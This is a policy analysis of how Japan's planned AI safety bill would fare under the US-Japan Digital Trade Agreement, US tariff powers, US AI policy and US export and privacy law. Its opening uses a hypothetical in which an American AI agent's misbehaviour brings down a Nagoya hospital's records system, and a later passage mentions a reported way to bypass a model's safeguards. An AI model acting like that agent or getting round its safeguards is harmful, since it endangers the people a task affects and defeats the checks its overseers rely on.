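Japan mostly wants information other than source code. In the hypothetical case of the Nagoya hospital, officials could learn from the logs what the American agent did before the records system went down, and from the test results how often it had misbehaved earlier. Article 17 covers neither the logs nor the test results. Officials might also want the program that should have stopped the agent. That program is source code, but an investigation of one particular attack fits the article's exception well.

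Japan would have more difficulty if it asked every developer for code in advance. The table shows how the agreement applies to several requirements Japan might impose.

| Possible Japanese requirement | Position under the 2019 agreement |
|---|---|
| Test results, incident reports and logs | No rule against it |
| Code of a safety filter, after an incident | Allowed for a specific investigation, with safeguards against disclosure |
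| Code of a safety filter, before a product goes on sale | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| Model weights | Unclear |
| Logs kept on servers in Japan, as a condition of doing business | Forbidden unless an exception applies |
| A representative in Japan | No rule against it |

It is unclear whether Article 17 of the US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement protects model weights, because the agreement does not define source code. Read literally, the article does not cover them, since nobody writes weights as instructions. US officials would surely reply that weights are worth far more than most code and deserve at least the same protection. Japan can avoid this argument because the outline does not ask for weights.

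The rule on servers matters more. A developer's Tokyo office may be unable to produce logs that its headquarters keeps in California. Article 12 bars Japan from imposing the obvious remedy, which is to make developers store a copy in Japan as a condition for doing business there. The two governments made an exception for financial companies but not for AI developers. Financial companies may have to use local servers if regulators cannot get immediate and complete access to data held abroad.

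#### Equal treatment

Article 8 bars Japan from treating an American digital product less favourably than other "like" products. A footnote extends the comparison to products from third countries, so Japan also cannot favour a Chinese model over an American one.

Japan's bill would apply to all providers, wherever they are based, but Japan might not be able to enforce it equally. If OpenAI and DeepSeek both exceeded the performance threshold and ignored a demand, officials could pursue OpenAI through its Tokyo office and Japanese customers, while DeepSeek might have nothing in Japan to seize. If Japan punished only OpenAI, the US government could complain that Japan had treated the Chinese company better. Japan could answer that it had sent both companies the same demand, and it would be wise to keep proof.

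The threshold could also cause a dispute if, for example, it covered Claude but not a somewhat weaker Chinese model, since the two products would then carry different duties. Japan would argue that a model able to play a central part in a major cyberattack is not "like" one that cannot. That argument would be good if officials based the threshold on published tests, but poor if they seemed to have chosen it with certain companies in mind.

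It is also debatable whether a model that customers only use remotely counts as a digital product. The definition covers a computer program made for commercial sale that "can be transmitted electronically". A model can be transmitted this way even if its developer never sends it to anyone.

#### Security and the lack of a court

Even if a Japanese measure broke one of these rules, Article 4 would let Japan take any measure "that it considers necessary" to protect its essential security interests, which leaves much of the decision to Japan. The United States has long argued that other countries cannot second-guess its own use of similar clauses, so challenging Japan's use of this one would be awkward. The exception would easily cover rules against AI-assisted biological attacks, but not an order about a minor data leak.

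Another exception, from the World Trade Organization's agreement on services, covers measures necessary to protect human life or health or to maintain public order, provided they do not discriminate arbitrarily. This exception is harder to use than Article 4 because Japan would have to show that its measure was necessary.

US officials could also cite Article 19, which encourages risk-based approaches to cybersecurity over prescriptive regulation. But the two countries promised only to "endeavor" to follow it, and a law limited to the most capable models and the most serious dangers is already fairly risk-based. US officials would have a stronger case against a long list of compulsory safeguards.

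The US-Japan Digital Trade Agreement has no panel to settle disputes, so the US government could complain, negotiate or withdraw on four months' notice, but it could not get a ruling that Japan had to obey. Withdrawing from the agreement would make little sense, because it protects American companies' source code. The agreement does not cover government procurement, so Japanese ministries could refuse to buy from an uncooperative developer without breaking it, though other trade agreements might limit them.

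### Tariffs and trade complaints

The US government is more likely to use tariffs than legal arguments if it wants to stop a foreign digital rule. In June 2025 Trump broke off trade talks with Canada over its digital services tax, and Canada dropped the tax within days. In August he threatened substantial tariffs and limits on chip exports against countries whose digital taxes or regulations he considered discriminatory. In December the US Trade Representative threatened fees or restrictions on European service companies in a dispute over the EU's digital rules.

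American companies have asked for similar pressure on Japan. In March 2025 the American Chamber of Commerce in Japan gave USTR a list of six trade barriers that included rules on large technology companies, according to Asia Business Daily's *Will 'Digital Regulation' Be Included in Japan-US Mutual Regulation*. The US government also objected to Japan's smartphone law, but Japan concluded a broad trade deal with the United States without giving up the law, which took full effect in December 2025.

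In an April 2026 letter, a coalition asked the US Trade Representative to prioritize discriminatory digital practices in Asia when choosing its next trade investigations, and named South Korea, Japan, India and China (Consumer Choice Center, 2026). Most of the letter's detail concerned South Korea, which had made specific promises about digital rules in its own deal with the United States.

#### What is left of the tariff powers

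Japan's July 2025 deal set a 15% tariff on most of its exports to the United States, including cars, in return for promises that included $550 billion in investment. At first Trump relied largely on an emergency powers law to impose tariffs, but in February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the law did not authorise them. The government then turned to other statutes. Hughes Hubbard's *日本企業のための米国ニュースレター* (2026) explained three of them to Japanese companies in July.

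Section 122 of the Trade Act of 1974 allows a general import surcharge, but only for 150 days unless Congress extends it. The Court of International Trade ruled against the government's use of it, although an appeals court let officials keep collecting the surcharge in the meantime. Section 232 of the Trade Expansion Act of 1962 allows tariffs on particular goods, such as metals or medicines, whose import threatens national security. Under the 2025 deal, Japan pays 15% on medicines that would otherwise face a 100% tariff. The US government could threaten to withdraw concessions like this, but they have no legal connection with AI.

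Section 301 of the 1974 act is the natural choice for a dispute over regulation. It lets USTR act against a country that breaks a trade agreement with the United States, or whose unreasonable or discriminatory measures burden American commerce. USTR must first investigate and consult the other government, and it normally has 12 months to decide. If the Diet passed the AI bill in June 2027 and USTR opened a case at once, tariffs could follow around June 2028, possibly before Japan had issued any orders under the law.

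In mid-2026, Japan was already the subject of two Section 301 investigations, one into forced labour and the other into excess manufacturing capacity. Neither was about AI. The forced labour investigation had led USTR to propose a 12.5% tariff on Japan. Mondaq's *USTR Section 301 Investigations and the Evolving US Tariff Regime* (2026) warned Japanese companies that the 15% tariff rate in the bilateral deal might not fully cap future duties.

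Even a small tariff would hurt Japan far more than the AI law could hurt an American developer. The United States imported about $148 billion of Japanese goods in 2024, so one extra percentage point of tariff would come to nearly $1.5 billion a year, more than 2,300 times the reported maximum fine. If the Japanese government took a tariff threat seriously, it might well drop part of the bill. But the threat would look disproportionate to the fine, and American importers would pay much of the tariff.

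### Whether the bill singles out American companies

The industry objects that foreign AI laws fall mainly on American companies. Nagrath (2026) makes this argument in *The EU AI Act’s Costs to American Innovation*, written for the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank. Of the 12 developers whose models have probably passed the EU's threshold of 10²⁵ operations, seven are American and one is European. American companies therefore bear most of the compliance costs, while Chinese developers, which have few European users, can spend their money on research and winning customers elsewhere.

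Her other main objection is to how the EU calculates fines. The EU can fine providers of general-purpose models up to 3% of turnover. For Microsoft, which had $281.7 billion in revenue in fiscal 2025, that could reach $8.5 billion, about two-thirds of the roughly $13 billion a year its AI business was on course to bring in. Japan's reported maximum is $628,000 whatever a company earns, so this objection does not apply there.

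The argument about who bears the burden does apply to Japan's law, which might at first cover only American companies and perhaps one or two Chinese ones. Jiji's report that the panel apparently had OpenAI and Anthropic in mind would also help anyone who wanted to portray the bill as aimed at the United States.

A rule can mostly affect American companies because they sell most of the products it covers. If Japan set safety standards for large passenger jets, Boeing would bear much of the cost, but few people would call that protectionism if Airbus had to meet the same standards. Discrimination means treating similar products differently because of where they come from. Japan would undermine its case that the law is not discriminatory if it exempted a Japanese model that passed the same tests as Claude.

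The Business Software Alliance (BSA), an American industry group whose members include OpenAI and Microsoft, makes a similar distinction. *US-Japan Technology Prosperity Deal* (2026), its paper for the State Department, accepts requirements that are based on risk, proportionate and tailored to legitimate goals, but rejects blanket exclusions based on a supplier's nationality or ownership. The paper addresses cloud computing and government support, not AI safety, but the November outline meets its criteria fairly well.

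The Computer & Communications Industry Association (CCIA), a lobby for large technology companies, is less accommodating. It objected to Japan's voluntary code on generative AI and copyright. In its summary, CCIA (2026) argued that the code did not adequately reflect how developers train large models, and it opposed disclosure to people who were only considering a lawsuit. Since CCIA opposed a voluntary code, it will probably oppose a law with penalties too. However, much of its complaint was about giving information to private opponents in court, whereas the AI bill would give information to officials who must keep it confidential.

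CCIA can also complain directly to US trade negotiators through the list of foreign digital barriers it sends USTR every year. CCIA's *Mapping Digital Trade Provisions* (2026) tracks what other countries have promised in Trump's trade deals and has a separate category for source code disclosure. If Japan's final bill let officials demand source code without a specific investigation, CCIA would already have a basis for objecting.

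### America's own rules for advanced AI

If US officials objected to Japan's revision, they would have to explain why they opposed measures there that they were taking or considering at home. On 2 June 2026, Trump signed an executive order on advanced AI that asks developers to let the government examine certain new models before release. McDermott's *New executive order shifts US AI policy toward national security* reports that developers are to share these models up to 30 days before giving them to other partners. Security agencies are to work out how to evaluate the risks.

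The scheme is voluntary, though an earlier draft had a compulsory 90-day review, according to 商傳媒's *美國AI監管政策拉鋸戰開打* (2026), a Taiwanese news report. Trump called off a signing planned for 21 May because he disliked parts of the text, and officials then negotiated with the companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman praised the result as a good balance. Cybersecurity experts doubted that a voluntary scheme would hold developers to account.

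The White House's order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins by refusing to stifle innovation through "overly burdensome regulation". Alston & Bird's *New Executive Order Promotes AI Innovation While Strengthening Cybersecurity Defenses* notes that the order also rules out any licensing or advance approval of models. In principle, then, the administration dislikes compulsion, which is the main thing Japan wants to add to its law.

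The two systems would seldom conflict. The American scheme applies before release, when Japan's would apparently require nothing of developers. Japan would use its compulsory powers mainly when a model had caused serious harm or might cause it. An American official could accept this and still support the order's ban on licensing, but not if Japan later required models to be approved before release.

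#### The Great American AI Act

Congress has considered duties much tougher than Japan's. On 4 June 2026 Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, published a 269-page draft called the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act. It would require developers with annual revenue above $500 million to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks, report critical safety incidents within 15 days (24 hours if the danger is imminent), and pay an independent organisation to check every six months that they are meeting their safety requirements.

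The draft's maximum fine is $1 million a day, so the fine for one day could exceed the entire reported Japanese fine, and the fine for 30 days could be 48 times as large. NetChoice, another technology lobby, objected that the audits and data sharing could expose trade secrets. Safety groups objected that the draft would block state laws on model development for three years.

The draft is only a proposal, but it gives Japan a useful reply to American critics. Japan can also already point to California's law, which the working group's 18 November draft cited as a reason for binding rules, according to 日本時事新聞. If Congress passed a similar law, developers could send much the same incident report to both governments, and American companies would have less reason to object to Japan's reporting duty.

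#### Trump's statements and the new Congress

Trump's remarks on AI regulation in November 2026 were mixed. Early in the month he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (November 2026). On 19 November he told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", Bloomberg reported in *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026).

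The second statement matters more for Japan because he addressed it to other governments. But he did not define "robust", and Japan could fairly describe its bill as a narrow guardrail. His judgment might also depend on who complains to him, and a protest from one large developer could influence him more than the details of the text. Anthropic, which asked Japan for binding rules, is unlikely to protest.

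Democrats won both houses of Congress in the November elections and take control in January 2027. The law firm WilmerHale, in *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (November 2026), expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda, with hearings and subpoenas. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (November 2026) judges strong AI legislation much more likely, though it would still need Trump's signature.

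The new majority could help Japan by passing a comparable law or criticising tariffs on an ally over AI safety. It could not easily stop the tariffs, because USTR can impose them under Section 301 without a vote in Congress. Japanese drafters may still be settling details while the new committees write their own bills.

### Reasons for the two governments to cooperate

In October 2025 the United States and Japan signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, which covers AI, quantum computing, biotechnology and other fields. It provides for cooperation between Japan's AI Safety Institute (AISI) and its American counterpart, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). The deal is a statement of intentions, so neither government could use it to force the other to share a test result, but it gives Japanese officials a regular forum for discussing the bill with US officials before it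 causes a dispute.

In 2024 the institutes jointly published comparisons of the two countries' guidance on AI risk, which help a company see where the same documents would satisfy both. They could also compare the countries' safety tests, which would bring the two countries closer to the shared evaluations that Anthropic has requested.

After a two-day meeting in Washington in October 2026, the US and Japanese business councils asked their governments to make AI governance consistent between the two countries, according to the Thai news agency InfoQuest (2026).

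The US government also has a commercial reason for restraint. It wants allies to build on American AI, and heavy pressure over a safety law would strengthen the Japanese politicians who want less dependence on it. American companies, which would lose customers if Japan insisted on an entirely domestic AI industry, already worry about this. BSA cited an Oxford Economics estimate that such a policy would cost Japan $58.2 billion in economic gains by 2035.

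US officials and trade groups would most likely respond quietly, by commenting on the draft, asking for strong protection of trade secrets and pressing for a definition of serious harm close to California's. The US Trade Representative might list the law in its annual report on trade barriers. Tariffs seem unlikely over the bill as now outlined. They would become much more likely if Japan added compulsory approval before release, fines based on worldwide turnover or routine access to source code, or if Japanese officials ordered a popular American service to shut down.

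### When US law forbids an answer

The US government could also prevent a developer from answering Japan, and it recently showed that it can act quickly. On 12 June 2026, it ordered Anthropic to suspend access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5, for all foreign nationals inside and outside the United States, including Anthropic's own employees. The company cut off every customer to be sure of complying, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026).

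The Commerce Department issued its order to Anthropic under its export control powers. This was the first known use of those powers against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic understood that the government was worried about a way to bypass Fable's safeguards. It disagreed that a narrow weakness justified withdrawing the model but complied immediately. The government lifted the order at the end of June.

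The order concerned the use of models, not safety records, so it does not prove that the government would block a report to Japan. But it made no exception for allies. BSA noted that by July the State Department was telling its diplomats to play down talk of an American "kill switch". BSA wants the two governments to promise to avoid such interruptions, and to give advance notice when security makes one unavoidable. Its proposed wording covers a country that cuts off its own companies' products, so it would not stop Japan from suspending an American service in Japan.

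US law might block some answers, depending on what Japan asked for. A company should rarely have trouble sharing an average failure rate or a general account of its safeguards. A working method for breaking into computers is more sensitive, because US export rules restrict some technology for intrusion software. Giving restricted technology to a foreign official can count as an export, even at a meeting in California. The rules exempt information shared to disclose a vulnerability or respond to a cyber incident. That exemption would probably cover most of what Japan needed after the attack in Nagoya.

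Nuclear questions are harder because US law treats much information about nuclear weapon design as secret from the moment someone produces it, even outside government. Anthropic has tested its models for nuclear risks with the US agency that looks after the country's nuclear weapons. If Japanese officials asked exactly what a model had got right, Anthropic might break US law by answering. The June executive order could create more such cases, since security agencies may classify what they learn from testing new models.

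US law may also keep Japanese officials from getting the logs. The Stored Communications Act generally bars companies that carry or store the public's messages from giving their contents to a foreign government, and it may well apply to conversations with an AI service. The hospital in Nagoya could consent to the release of its own logs. To check other customers' logs for attacks by the same agent, officials would need those customers' consent or American help. The CLOUD Act lets some foreign governments request data directly from companies, but only under a special agreement with the United States and only to investigate serious crimes. An ordinary demand under the AI law would not qualify.

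A US developer facing conflicting demands from the two governments would almost certainly obey its own. Deliberately violating US export controls can bring a fine of up to $1 million and 20 years in prison, compared with ¥100 million and a reported maximum of one year in Japan. Japan could not rely on the 2019 agreement either, because under Article 4 the US government also does not have to allow access to information it considers vital to its security.

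The accounts of the November outline do not mention a defence for companies whose own government forbids them to answer. Without one, Japan could punish a developer that wanted to cooperate, but a broad defence could let developers use American secrecy as an excuse that Japanese officials would have no easy way to check. The bill could instead require a company to identify the US rule or order that stops it from answering and hand over everything else. AISI could then ask CAISI for the withheld information, which the US government might share with an ally even if it would not let a company do so.
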